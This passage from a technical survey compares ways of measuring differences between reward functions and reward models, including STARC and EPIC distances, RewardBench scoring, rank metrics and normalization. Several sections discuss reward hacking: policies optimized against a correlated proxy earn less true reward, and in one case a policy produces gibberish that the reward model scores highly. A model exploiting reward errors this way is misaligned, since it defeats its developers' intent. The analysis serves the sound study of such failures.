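| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

The first column contains EPIC and DARD as originally defined, and STARC beats both by more than 0.07. With weighted norms, the lead over EPIC shrinks to about 0.04 or less, so much of the original lead came from EPIC's use of impossible transitions. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that doesn't average over next states and is therefore not a STARC distance.

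STARC distances with other norms had correlations as low as 0.707, so the choice of norm still matters among distances that are equivalent in theory. Removing the scale mattered even more. When Skalse and colleagues skipped the division that removes it, the correlation for VAL with the L2 norm fell from 0.856 to 0.146.

These environments probably favoured VAL. Skalse and colleagues drew a separate random reward for every next state, which gives S′-redistribution a large role.

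"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" also tests a STARC distance on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Reacher's states are continuous, so computing the distance required training a neural network to estimate the value function for each reward. With the L2 norm, the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones.

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
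|---|---|---|
| Shaped version of the true reward | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but their values are inaccurate. The estimated distance to an equivalent reward is more than half of 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so all noise counts as distance. That can't explain the last row, where the estimate is too low. Independent errors in the two value functions would explain both the high and the low estimates, because they make any two rewards look less related and so move every estimate towards 1.41. EPIC and DARD don't need a learned value function, and both correctly gave a shaped reward a distance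 of 0 in the earlier Reacher test.

### One prompt and one response

For a language model that answers a single prompt, VAL needs no learned value function. There are no later rewards, so V(x) is just the average score of the policy's responses to prompt x. The canonical reward is

r(x, y) − average of r(x, Y) over the responses Y that π writes to x.

Adding an offset C(x) raises both terms by the same amount and changes nothing. S′-redistribution can't occur in text generation.

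Next, we divide these centred scores by their root mean square over all prompts and sampled responses. We then measure the difference between the two models' scores with the same norm and halve it, which gives a distance of √((1 − ρ) / 2). This is the same formula as in EPIC, but ρ is now the correlation between the two models' centred scores.

Over the six responses in the running example, the raw scores of Models A and B have a correlation of −0.69, which would give a distance of 0.92. Subtracting each prompt's average leaves 1, 0, −1, 1, 0 and −1 for Model A and 3, 0, −3, 3, 0 and −3 for Model B, so the correlation becomes 1 and the distance 0. Raw correlations can be wrong to any extent because, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show, offsets can be chosen to give the share of variance between prompts any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

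Two responses per prompt are enough to estimate ρ. Subtracting a pair's average reward from each response's reward leaves half the margin for one and minus half for the other, so the correlation depends only on the margins. The estimate is the sum of the products of the two models' margins, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squared margins. An ordinary preference dataset therefore has the responses needed, although they may come from policies other than the one of interest.

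EPIC's formula doesn't reliably centre the scores by prompt. A finished text contains its prompt, so one could describe the score as a function of the final state alone. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) works out this case for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. When the reward depends only on the next state, EPIC's canonicalization subtracts a single constant, so the distance depends on the raw correlation. That is convenient for images of a robot pursuing one goal. For the six responses, however, the correlation would be −0.69 again, because EPIC's averages include impossible steps from prompt 1 to a response to prompt 2. If the score is instead a function of prompt and response, EPIC does subtract an average for each prompt, but it draws the responses without regard to the prompt, so most of them would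 be answers to other questions.

The distance uses one norm for all prompts, so scale factors that differ between prompts affect it. If a model triples Model A's gaps for prompt 1 and keeps those for prompt 2 the same, the correlation is 0.89 and the distance is 0.23, although both models rank the responses to each prompt identically. The difference matters in training with a KL penalty because, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, such rescaling changes the balance between reward and penalty at a fixed β.

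### Which policy writes the responses

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Weighting them equally would be pointless even if it were possible, so one has to sample responses from some policy. The distance then depends very little on responses that this policy rarely produces.

Suppose a policy answers prompt 1 with response a 49.95% of the time, b 49.95% of the time and c 0.1% of the time. Model A scores them 1, 0 and −1. A faulty model scores them 1, 0 and 2, so it wrongly ranks c first. Under this policy, the correlation between the two models is 0.98 and the distance is 0.09. If the policy wrote the three responses equally often, the correlation would be −0.5 and the distance would be 0.87.

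How far one can trust the small distance depends on how far training moves the policy. Let D be the distance, π the policy that wrote the samples and π′ the trained policy. Measure each model's gain from switching to π′ in standard deviations of its centred scores under π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two gains differ by at most

2D × √χ²,

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (π′(y | x) / π(y | x) − 1)² over responses from π.

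A policy that writes a with probability 0.75 and b otherwise has a χ² of 0.25, so the gains can differ by at most 0.09. Its gain under the faulty model is 0.50, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.40 under Model A. A policy that always writes c has a χ² of 999, which raises the limit to 5.97. Its gain is 2.99 under the faulty model and −2.99 under Model A, so the gains differ by about as much as the limit allows, and the limit no longer guarantees any gain under Model A.

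In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on the same idea. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They found reward hacking in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. In each case, the two rewards were correlated under the base policy, but the correlation no longer held when they optimized the proxy. They also prove that penalizing chi-squared divergence from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. The penalty must be heavier when the correlation is weaker.

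Their correlation subtracts one overall average rather than a separate average for each prompt. If the base policy writes the six responses in the running example equally often, Model B has a correlation of −0.69 with Model A and doesn't count as a proxy for it, even though both models give the highest score to the same response for every prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the correlation would fix this without affecting the gains.

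### Comparing distributions of scores

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, applied a related method to language reward models. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of annotators. They wanted a measure to detect differences among the highest scores, which comparing averages can miss.

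They first rescale each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over all prompts together. They then compare the two sets of scores using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This relies on a similarity k(u, v) that is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With u and u′ standing for scores from the first model and v and v′ for scores from the second,

MMD² = average k(u, u′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 × average k(u, v).

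If the two models' scores have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Wolf and colleagues tracked the MMD on 2,000 held-out prompts during training. In their most successful setup, they trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the same point each time. The MMD fell at first, then rose at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. The average proxy and gold scores also came closer together from round to round.

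A distance between distributions can be zero even when two models give high scores to different responses, because it doesn't depend on which response each score belongs to. After rescaling, Model A's six scores are ±0.29, ±0.88 and ±1.46. Its negative, which gives the worst response to every prompt the highest score, has the same six values in a different order. The MMD between them is zero, although their correlation is −1.

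The MMD can also be positive when the preference data cannot distinguish two models. Model A′, which has the same gaps as Model A but different offsets, has rescaled scores of ±0.90, ±1.00 and ±1.09, so its MMD from A is positive. Wolf and colleagues prove that their rescaling removes an offset and scale factor shared by all prompts, but the comparisons leave a larger class of changes undetermined.

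The rise in the first round probably reflected a real problem, since the gold score also collapsed in that round, falling below zero at KL divergences above about 200. But the collapse was visible from the gold score alone, without the MMD. Both models had scored the same responses, so the correlation between their scores could have been computed from the same data. The scores could not have been centred by prompt, however, because that requires at least two responses per prompt and the method samples only one.

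### What to measure the distance from

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances when a dataset contains the true rewards, because they avoid the need to train policies. Simulated environments can supply these true rewards. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), for example, uses EPIC to track a reward learned from comparisons in a small grid. The learned reward's distance from the true reward began to increase after 400,000 time steps, so longer training seemed to make the learned reward worse.

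Even when the reference reward is known, a smaller distance to it doesn't always mean a better policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies methods in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the code. The table gives the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward, measured on transitions from a competent policy.

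| | Meta-World (10 manipulation tasks) | MuJoCo (4 control tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards written by the language model | About 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Rank correlation between distance and benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The distances clearly separate the written rewards from random ones, but among the written rewards they barely predict which trains the better policy. Over five rounds of revision, most methods' rewards didn't move closer to the benchmark's. One likely reason for the weak prediction is that training was short and some rewards are easier to learn from than others, which EPIC isn't designed to measure. The transitions also came only from a competent policy, so the distances may have missed errors that matter early in training.

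For language models, there is usually no true reward to measure distances from. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, treats the true reward as hidden and assumes its correlation with the proxy is given, but in practice someone has to estimate that correlation. A larger reward model can stand in for the true reward, but the distance then measures only how much two learned models disagree. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, all the ensemble members overrated responses with lists, so they would have looked close together on those responses.

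Human ratings of several responses to each prompt are a better reference, but noise in the ratings keeps the distance above zero. If half the variance of the centred ratings is noise, even a perfect reward model has a correlation of only 0.71 with the ratings, which is a distance of 0.38. A developer who doesn't know how noisy the ratings are can't tell how much of the distance comes from errors in the reward model.

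## Pairwise accuracy, rank correlations and leaderboards

Developers of language models usually have no true reward to measure distances from, only labels for which response is better. Most published comparisons of reward models therefore check whether the scores put responses in the right order.

### Metrics that use only the order

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which a reward model scores the preferred response higher. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring of n responses is the correct one.

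If the correct order of several responses is known, we can also compute a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It uses squared differences between ranks, so one response three places out counts for more than three responses each one place out.

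Suppose the correct order of four responses is a, b, c, d.

| Order under the reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall | Spearman | Best response first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c, d | 83% | 0.67 | 0.80 | No |
| a, b, d, c | 83% | 0.67 | 0.80 | Yes |
| a, d, c, b | 50% | 0.00 | 0.20 | Yes |

The last model orders pairs no better than chance, but best-of-4 sampling with it returns the best response. Without ties, Kendall's correlation equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it gives no information beyond accuracy over all the pairs.

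Pairwise accuracy and rank correlations don't depend on the scale or the prompt offset if they are computed for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change these metrics either, even if the function differs between prompts. This makes them safe for comparing reward models with different units, but they discard the sizes of score differences, which can matter.

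### What the order leaves out

Suppose one reward function scores three responses 1.1, 1 and 0, and another scores them 10, 1 and 0. The two get identical results on every metric above, but they can disagree about which policy is better. A policy that always writes the middle response averages 1 under both functions. A policy that writes the best response half the time and the worst response the other half averages 0.55 under the first function and 5 under the second, so it is worse than the first policy under one function and better under the other. If the other two scores stay fixed, the mixed policy is better whenever the best response scores above 2.

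Comparisons between lotteries would reveal this difference, as would noisy labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would prefer the best response to the middle one 52% of the time with the first function and more than 99.9% of the time with the second. Pairwise accuracy doesn't capture the difference because it counts each pair only as right or wrong.

The two functions select the same response in best-of-n sampling, but they train different policies under a KL penalty, and no choice of β makes those policies match. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the optimal policy for the first function generates them with probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, while the optimal policy for the second generates the best response almost every time.

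The gap sizes also determine how much a selection error lowers the gold reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) uses a best-of-5 measure that divides the selected response's advantage over the average by the best response's advantage, both in gold reward. If a reward model selects the middle of our three responses, the same calculation gives 0.75 when the gold scores are 1.1, 1 and 0, but −0.42 when they are 10, 1 and 0. Offsets and rescaling don't affect this measure, but other order-preserving changes to the gold scores can.

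### Ranking policies instead of responses

Researchers also use Spearman's and Kendall's correlations to compare rankings of whole policies. A common way to rank policies is to average the scores of each policy's responses and sort by the averages. Because the scores are averaged first, the ranking depends on their sizes as well as their order.

We can add a third policy to the example, one that always writes the worst response. The first function ranks the policies middle, mixed, worst, and the second ranks them mixed, middle, worst. The Spearman correlation between these rankings is 0.5, although the two functions rank the responses identically. If all policies answer the same prompts, offsets and a common scale factor don't affect the policy ranking, but the relative sizes of the reward gaps between responses do.

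Converting scores to ranks within each prompt before averaging avoids this. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did so in *RewardBench 2* when they investigated whether reward models favour text from the language model they were built on. They scored eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and compared average ranks rather than average rewards, because the reward models had very different score ranges. Reward models ranked their own base model's responses slightly higher than other reward models did.

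In the lottery example, average ranks don't show whether the middle or the mixed policy is better, because both have an average rank of 2 and each wins half of the comparisons between them. Using ranks here means assuming that the step from worst to middle is worth as much as the step from middle to best.

### How RewardBench computes its score

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench. Its main part has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A fifth section, Prior Sets, contains about 17,200 pairs from older datasets.

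A reward model gets a pair right only if the chosen response scores strictly higher. A tie therefore counts as an error, and a model that gave every response the same score would get 0%, not the 50% expected from guessing. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10.

Within most sections, every prompt has equal weight. In Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues give mathematics and code equal weight, although there are 447 mathematics prompts and 984 code prompts. In Prior Sets, each dataset has equal weight, so a pair from the smallest dataset (221 pairs) counts about 41 times as much as a pair from the largest (9,000 pairs). The final score is a weighted average of the five sections, in which Prior Sets has half the weight of each other section.

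These weights are unrelated to reward units, but they can change the order of the models. RM-Mistral-7B scores 79.3 and StableLM 2 12B Chat scores 77.4. Without Prior Sets, StableLM would lead by 81.0 to 79.8.

StableLM has no layer that outputs a reward. Its developers trained it by direct preference optimization (DPO), so RewardBench scores each response by log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The score omits the factor β and the prompt offset, but neither changes which response scores higher.

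The reference model doesn't cancel when two responses' implicit rewards are compared. Suppose a policy generates y1 with probability 0.02 and y2 with probability 0.10, while its reference model generates them with probabilities 0.01 and 0.20. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so y1 has the higher implicit reward even though the policy generates y2 more often. Using the wrong reference model would change the two scores by different amounts and could reverse the result. Users of the benchmark's software, AllenAI's *RewardBench*, have to name the reference model when they evaluate a DPO model.

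### What RewardBench 2 changes

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a reward model has to score one correct response higher than three incorrect ones, which lowers the accuracy expected from guessing to 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Precise Instruction Following has 160 prompts and Focus, which tests whether responses stay on topic, has 495, so each instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as each Focus prompt. At 40% accuracy, the standard error for Precise Instruction Following is about 4 percentage points.

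The sixth domain, Ties, contains 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," that have several equally good answers. Malik and colleagues combine two tests, whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one and whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

The margin test depends on more than the order of the scores. Suppose the correct answers red, green and blue score 4, 3 and 2, and the incorrect answer brown scores 1. If we measure the margin from the lowest correct answer to the highest incorrect one, it is 1, which is less than the 2-point spread among the correct answers, so the model fails. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, doesn't change the result. But if we shrink the part of each score above 2 to a tenth, the scores become 2.2, 2.1, 2 and 1.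 The order and the margin are the same, but the spread is now 0.2, so the model passes.

The Ties domain affects leaderboard rankings. Among the models that Malik and colleagues list, a Skywork reward model based on Qwen3 8B ranks sixth with 78.4 points. Without Ties, it would average 79.5 and rank third.

The benchmark also covers language models that act as judges instead of outputting rewards. Malik and colleagues asked each judge either to pick the best of the four responses or to rate each one from 1 to 10, and reported whichever method gave the better result. Judges often give several responses the same rating. If the correct response ties with one other for the top rating, the judge gets half a point, and if all four tie, it gets a quarter. A judge that rates every response 7 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing. It would score 0% under the original benchmark's strict rule.

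### How scale and offset can still matter

An offset can't change pairwise accuracy in exact arithmetic, but it can on a computer because many reward models run in half precision, a 16-bit format with only about three significant digits. This format can distinguish scores of 0.101 and 0.103. If the model's offset for that prompt were 10 higher, both scores would round to 10.1016, and RewardBench would count the tie as an error.

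Rounding also varies with the batch size, which is the number of texts the computer processes at once. In *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, published by Interconnects, one of RewardBench's developers measured the effect on 985 pairs. When the batch size rose from 1 to 20, the accuracy of a strong reward model rose from 76.4% to 77.6%, and that of an older model from 59.0% to 60.0%. Interconnects concludes that most results of this kind have an unavoidable error of 1 to 3%. The third- and fifth-placed models on the RewardBench 2 list are one point apart, a gap no larger than that error.

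The same article suggests that reward models with larger average margins should be less sensitive to this noise. In its data, the strong model's average margin was 2.6 and the older model's was 0.8, but their accuracies moved by almost the same amount. An average margin also depends on the model's units. Whether rounding reverses a pair depends on the pair's margin relative to the rounding error.

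Offsets can also affect a metric that pools responses to different prompts. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) present Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that includes 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program has checked for correctness. They measure the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one.

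With raw scores, a correct response to one prompt could score lower than an incorrect response to another because the prompts have different offsets. Frick and colleagues remove offset and scale by rescaling each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 before computing the AUC. An order-preserving transformation can still change the AUC, since it could raise a middle-ranked response's rescaled score from 0.5 to 0.9, moving it above responses to other prompts.

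### Predicting best-of-n results

A high score on one of these benchmarks is useful to a developer only if it predicts how good a language model's responses will be after optimization. Best-of-n sampling should be the easiest case to predict, because it uses only the order of the scores within each prompt.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold–proxy pairs. For each pair, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, and divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's, which cancels the gold model's offset and scale. For example, if the gold score rose from 1 to 3 with the proxy and from 1 to 5 with the gold model, the result would be 0.5.

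A proxy's accuracy on the pairs in RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share of the gain when policies chose the best of 1,280 responses. The 90 pairs of reward models in this comparison come from only ten models, so they are far from independent.

Wen and colleagues also sampled new responses and compared several metrics. Each figure below is the Spearman correlation between a metric and the share of the gain after best-of-n sampling or training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

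| Metric, averaged over prompts | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, 2 responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy, 5 responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation of scores | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Best-of-5 gain | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

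All the metrics that use five responses, except calibration error, predict about equally well. Kendall's correlation and accuracy should give the same result without ties, so the small difference between them probably comes from ties or from repeated sampling of responses. The Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards, but it predicts no better than the rank correlations. Calibration error measures the difference between accuracy and the value the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the reward margins, so it depends on the reward's scale. That scale does not affect the optimum of either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

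This is some evidence that discarding gap sizes does little harm, but the experiment wasn't a hard test. The ten reward models had the same base model, training recipe and penalty on large scores, so their gap sizes probably had similar distributions.

Malik and colleagues tested a more varied group of 113 reward models. They used a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. They chose a fairly weak model because stronger ones gave too many correct responses for the selection to matter much. Each reward model then selected one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average benchmark score of its selections was 0.87.

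### Equal accuracy, different over-optimization

Accuracy can predict average results well and still miss how a reward model behaves under strong optimization. Wen and colleagues examined this with the noise model from Gao and colleagues' example, in which the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let d be the share of the proxy's gain that is also a gain in gold reward. They calculate the relationship between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form:

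accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π.

An accuracy of 67% corresponds to a d of 1/4, 75% to 1/2, and 83% to 3/4. This kind of noise slows the rise in gold reward but never reverses it.

The measured results included clear exceptions. As the number of samples grew, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it eventually fell for nearly all the proxies, although their accuracies were similar. These proxies must therefore have made larger errors on the responses they scored highest, very few of which appear in the ordinary pairs used to calculate average accuracy.

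The choice of test pairs matters for the same reason. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results most closely when they paired middle-ranked responses with low-ranked ones. Pairs of high-ranked and middle-ranked responses predicted PPO results better, which they attribute to PPO moving the policy further towards high-scoring responses.

### Predicting results after training

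For PPO, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on the RewardBench pairs, lower than the 0.75 for best-of-n. In a separate comparison of KL penalties, the correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a weight of 0.05 and 0.63 with a weight of 0.10. The 0.61 and 0.48 both came from the same reward models without a penalty, so differences of this size between studies may not mean much.

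Malik and colleagues trained the Tulu model with PPO on 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Some of the reward models were built from Tulu models, so they shared the policy's lineage. Others were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained ancestor with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
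|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage, similar prompts, weak scores | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but training on them barely improved the policy. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three weak ones. Among the nine in the first row it is −0.26, and their PPO results are so close together that there is almost no variation to predict.

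Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than use the finished reward model. They didn't establish why lineage matters. It might be partly because reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model. Reward variance, which depends on the policy and affects how fast the policy learns, might also contribute.

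Differences in scale could also explain the gap. The main runs used β = 0.05 for every reward model, so the effective penalty was weaker for models whose rewards had a larger scale. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the different-lineage models with β = 0.0325, and the gap remained. This rules out a small mismatch in scale, but the two values of β differ by a factor of only about 1.5, and the scales of reward models can differ by more than that.

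### Why Spearman and Kendall failed in one study

Frick and colleagues used human votes to measure how well nine reward models worked for training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model. Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them. For each reward model, the researchers built a set of preference pairs and trained a policy on it by DPO. The chosen response in each pair was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was another at a randomly drawn rank. This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so differences in scale or offset can't have affected the results. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and three unmodified models.

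Frick and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human preferences best predicted the resulting human ratings, while Spearman's and Kendall's correlations had almost no relationship with them. Wen and colleagues found rank correlations about as good as accuracy. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Wen and colleagues ranked responses to a single prompt, while Frick and colleagues ranked 20 language models and compared the result with the ranking from human votes.

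Suppose a reward model scores responses only by which language model wrote them, with higher scores for stronger language models. It would rank all 20 language models perfectly. If the stronger language model wins 65% of comparisons, the reward model's accuracy would be 65%, close to the 66.6% of the best reward model in the training experiment. But it couldn't distinguish two responses from the same language model, which the DPO procedure required. Accuracy is a better guide than a ranking of language models because it tests individual pairs, but it can also fail, as in this example.

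Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its worst categories predicted human ratings better than its average accuracy did. Using a low quantile of accuracy across categories such as mathematics and coding raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human ratings.

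### How much six or nine reward models can show

More votes or test pairs make the measurement of each reward model more precise, but the precision of the correlation between a benchmark and later results depends on the number of reward models. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark across nine reward models. The usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and for a correlation of zero it would run from −0.66 to 0.66. They also compared many combinations of metrics and prompt categories, so some were likely to correlate strongly with the nine models' ratings by chance.

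The ratings were also noisy. They ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with an uncertainty of about 10 points. The unmodified Llama model was rated 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced policies rated slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 pairs of responses. In each pair, the chosen response meets criteria drawn from the user's needs, and the rejected one was written to avoid them. Human raters judged both kinds to be good in other respects. A scalar reward model is right only if it scores the chosen response strictly higher. The most accurate model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% in its best category.

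Ma and colleagues then used six scalar reward models with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, both for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO, and had a larger language model judge the responses. Benchmark accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. These were higher than the correlations for two earlier personalized benchmarks, but a random ordering of six models would produce correlations at least this high about 33% and 25% of the time, respectively.

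They also report a value of 0.92 for NDCG, a ranking measure that gives most weight to the top places. The value is high mostly because the benchmark put the best reward model first. With six models, NDCG would still be 0.90 if the other five were in the reverse of the correct order.

InternLM2 1.8B had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the six reward models, at 49% to 59% depending on the category, but the second-best results in both experiments. The policy's average judge score was 0.14 before PPO, and it rose to 0.33 after training with this reward model but fell to 0.08 with the much more accurate InternLM2 20B. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so the policy may have exploited reward model errors that don't show up on the benchmark pairs.

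### Why the studies differ

The table gives the correlation between each benchmark and the results after optimization. The correlations are Pearson for Malik and colleagues and for Frick and colleagues, and Spearman for the others.

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Standard benchmarks | 0.87 |
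| Wen and colleagues | 10 (90 pairs) | Best-of-1,280 | Gold reward | 0.75 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language model judge | 0.26 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Standard benchmarks | 0.72 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 (90 pairs) | PPO | Gold reward | 0.61 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language model judge | 0.37 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |

A high correlation is easier to get when the reward models vary widely in quality. The 113 models included poor ones, and any reasonable benchmark can separate a poor reward model from a good one. Frick and colleagues instead chose popular models with high RewardBench scores. Differences between such models are small, and some may reflect training choices that help on RewardBench without improving the model in general. Malik and colleagues found signs of this, since scores on the two versions of RewardBench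 were less closely related for other developers' models than for those they had trained themselves.

The studies also differ in how closely the test resembles the later use. Wen and colleagues used the same prompts to measure accuracy and to optimize the policies. When they replaced some of the test prompts with new ones from the same category, accuracy became a weaker predictor of the PPO results. The relationship will therefore probably be weaker than these correlations if a developer's users ask different kinds of questions from those in the benchmark, particularly if the developer is choosing among reward models that all score well.

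## Conventions for normalizing reward scores

Rank-based metrics avoid arbitrary offsets and scales, but developers often need actual numbers, either to train a policy or to publish results. They usually normalize the scores first:

normalized score = (r(x, y) − zero) / unit.

Preference data do not determine the zero of a reward score and determine its unit only loosely, so the developer has to choose both. Each can be the same for all prompts or differ from prompt to prompt, and what the scores mean depends on these choices.

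### One zero and one unit for all prompts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of RLHF, the researchers used responses that the initial language model wrote to the training prompts. They normalized the reward model with the mean m and standard deviation s of its scores for these responses:

(r(x, y) − m) / s.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" normalizes reward scores so that the initial model's responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This keeps the scale consistent, since the reward model was sometimes retrained while the policy was learning. A developer could instead set zero at the average score of human-written responses.

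Prompt offsets remain because m and s are the same for every prompt. Over the six responses in the running example, m is 1.5 and s is 1.71 for Model A, while for Model A′ they are −0.5 and 10.53. Response b therefore has a normalized score of −0.88 under Model A and 1.00 under Model A′, although the two models fit the preference data equally well.

Offsets also inflate the pooled standard deviation, so the one-point gap between a and b shrinks to 0.59 for A and 0.09 for A′, as in the earlier comparison of statistics. If the reference policy produces a, b and c equally often and β is 1, the probability of a under the optimal policy is 54% with normalized A and 37% with normalized A′.

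The convention is still in use. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports that the first attempts at reinforcement learning produced a policy that wrote empty lines and random characters, which the reward model scored highly. To stabilize training, the developers then normalized the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training. The policy then learned slowly, which they attribute to the cautious updates of PPO, their training algorithm. The normalization may have contributed. Subtracting m can't change the optimal policy, but dividing by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s, so it strengthened the KL penalty if the raw standard deviation was above 1.

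### One reference response per prompt

Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the offset exactly:

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

If the reward model's scale is right, a result of 1 means that annotators would prefer y to the reference 73% of the time, whatever the prompt. But if one prompt's reference is a wrong answer and another's is excellent, a mediocre response to the first prompt can score higher than a very good response to the second.

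Economists use similar conventions when they infer people's payoffs from their choices. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe them with one formula. The researcher picks an anchor policy μ and a function g, and requires that in every state s

average of r(s, a) over actions a from μ = g(s).

If μ always takes the same action, called the anchor action, and g is zero, that action has a reward of zero in every state. John Rust used this convention in a 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. If μ takes all actions equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response, so a single reference response is an anchor action.

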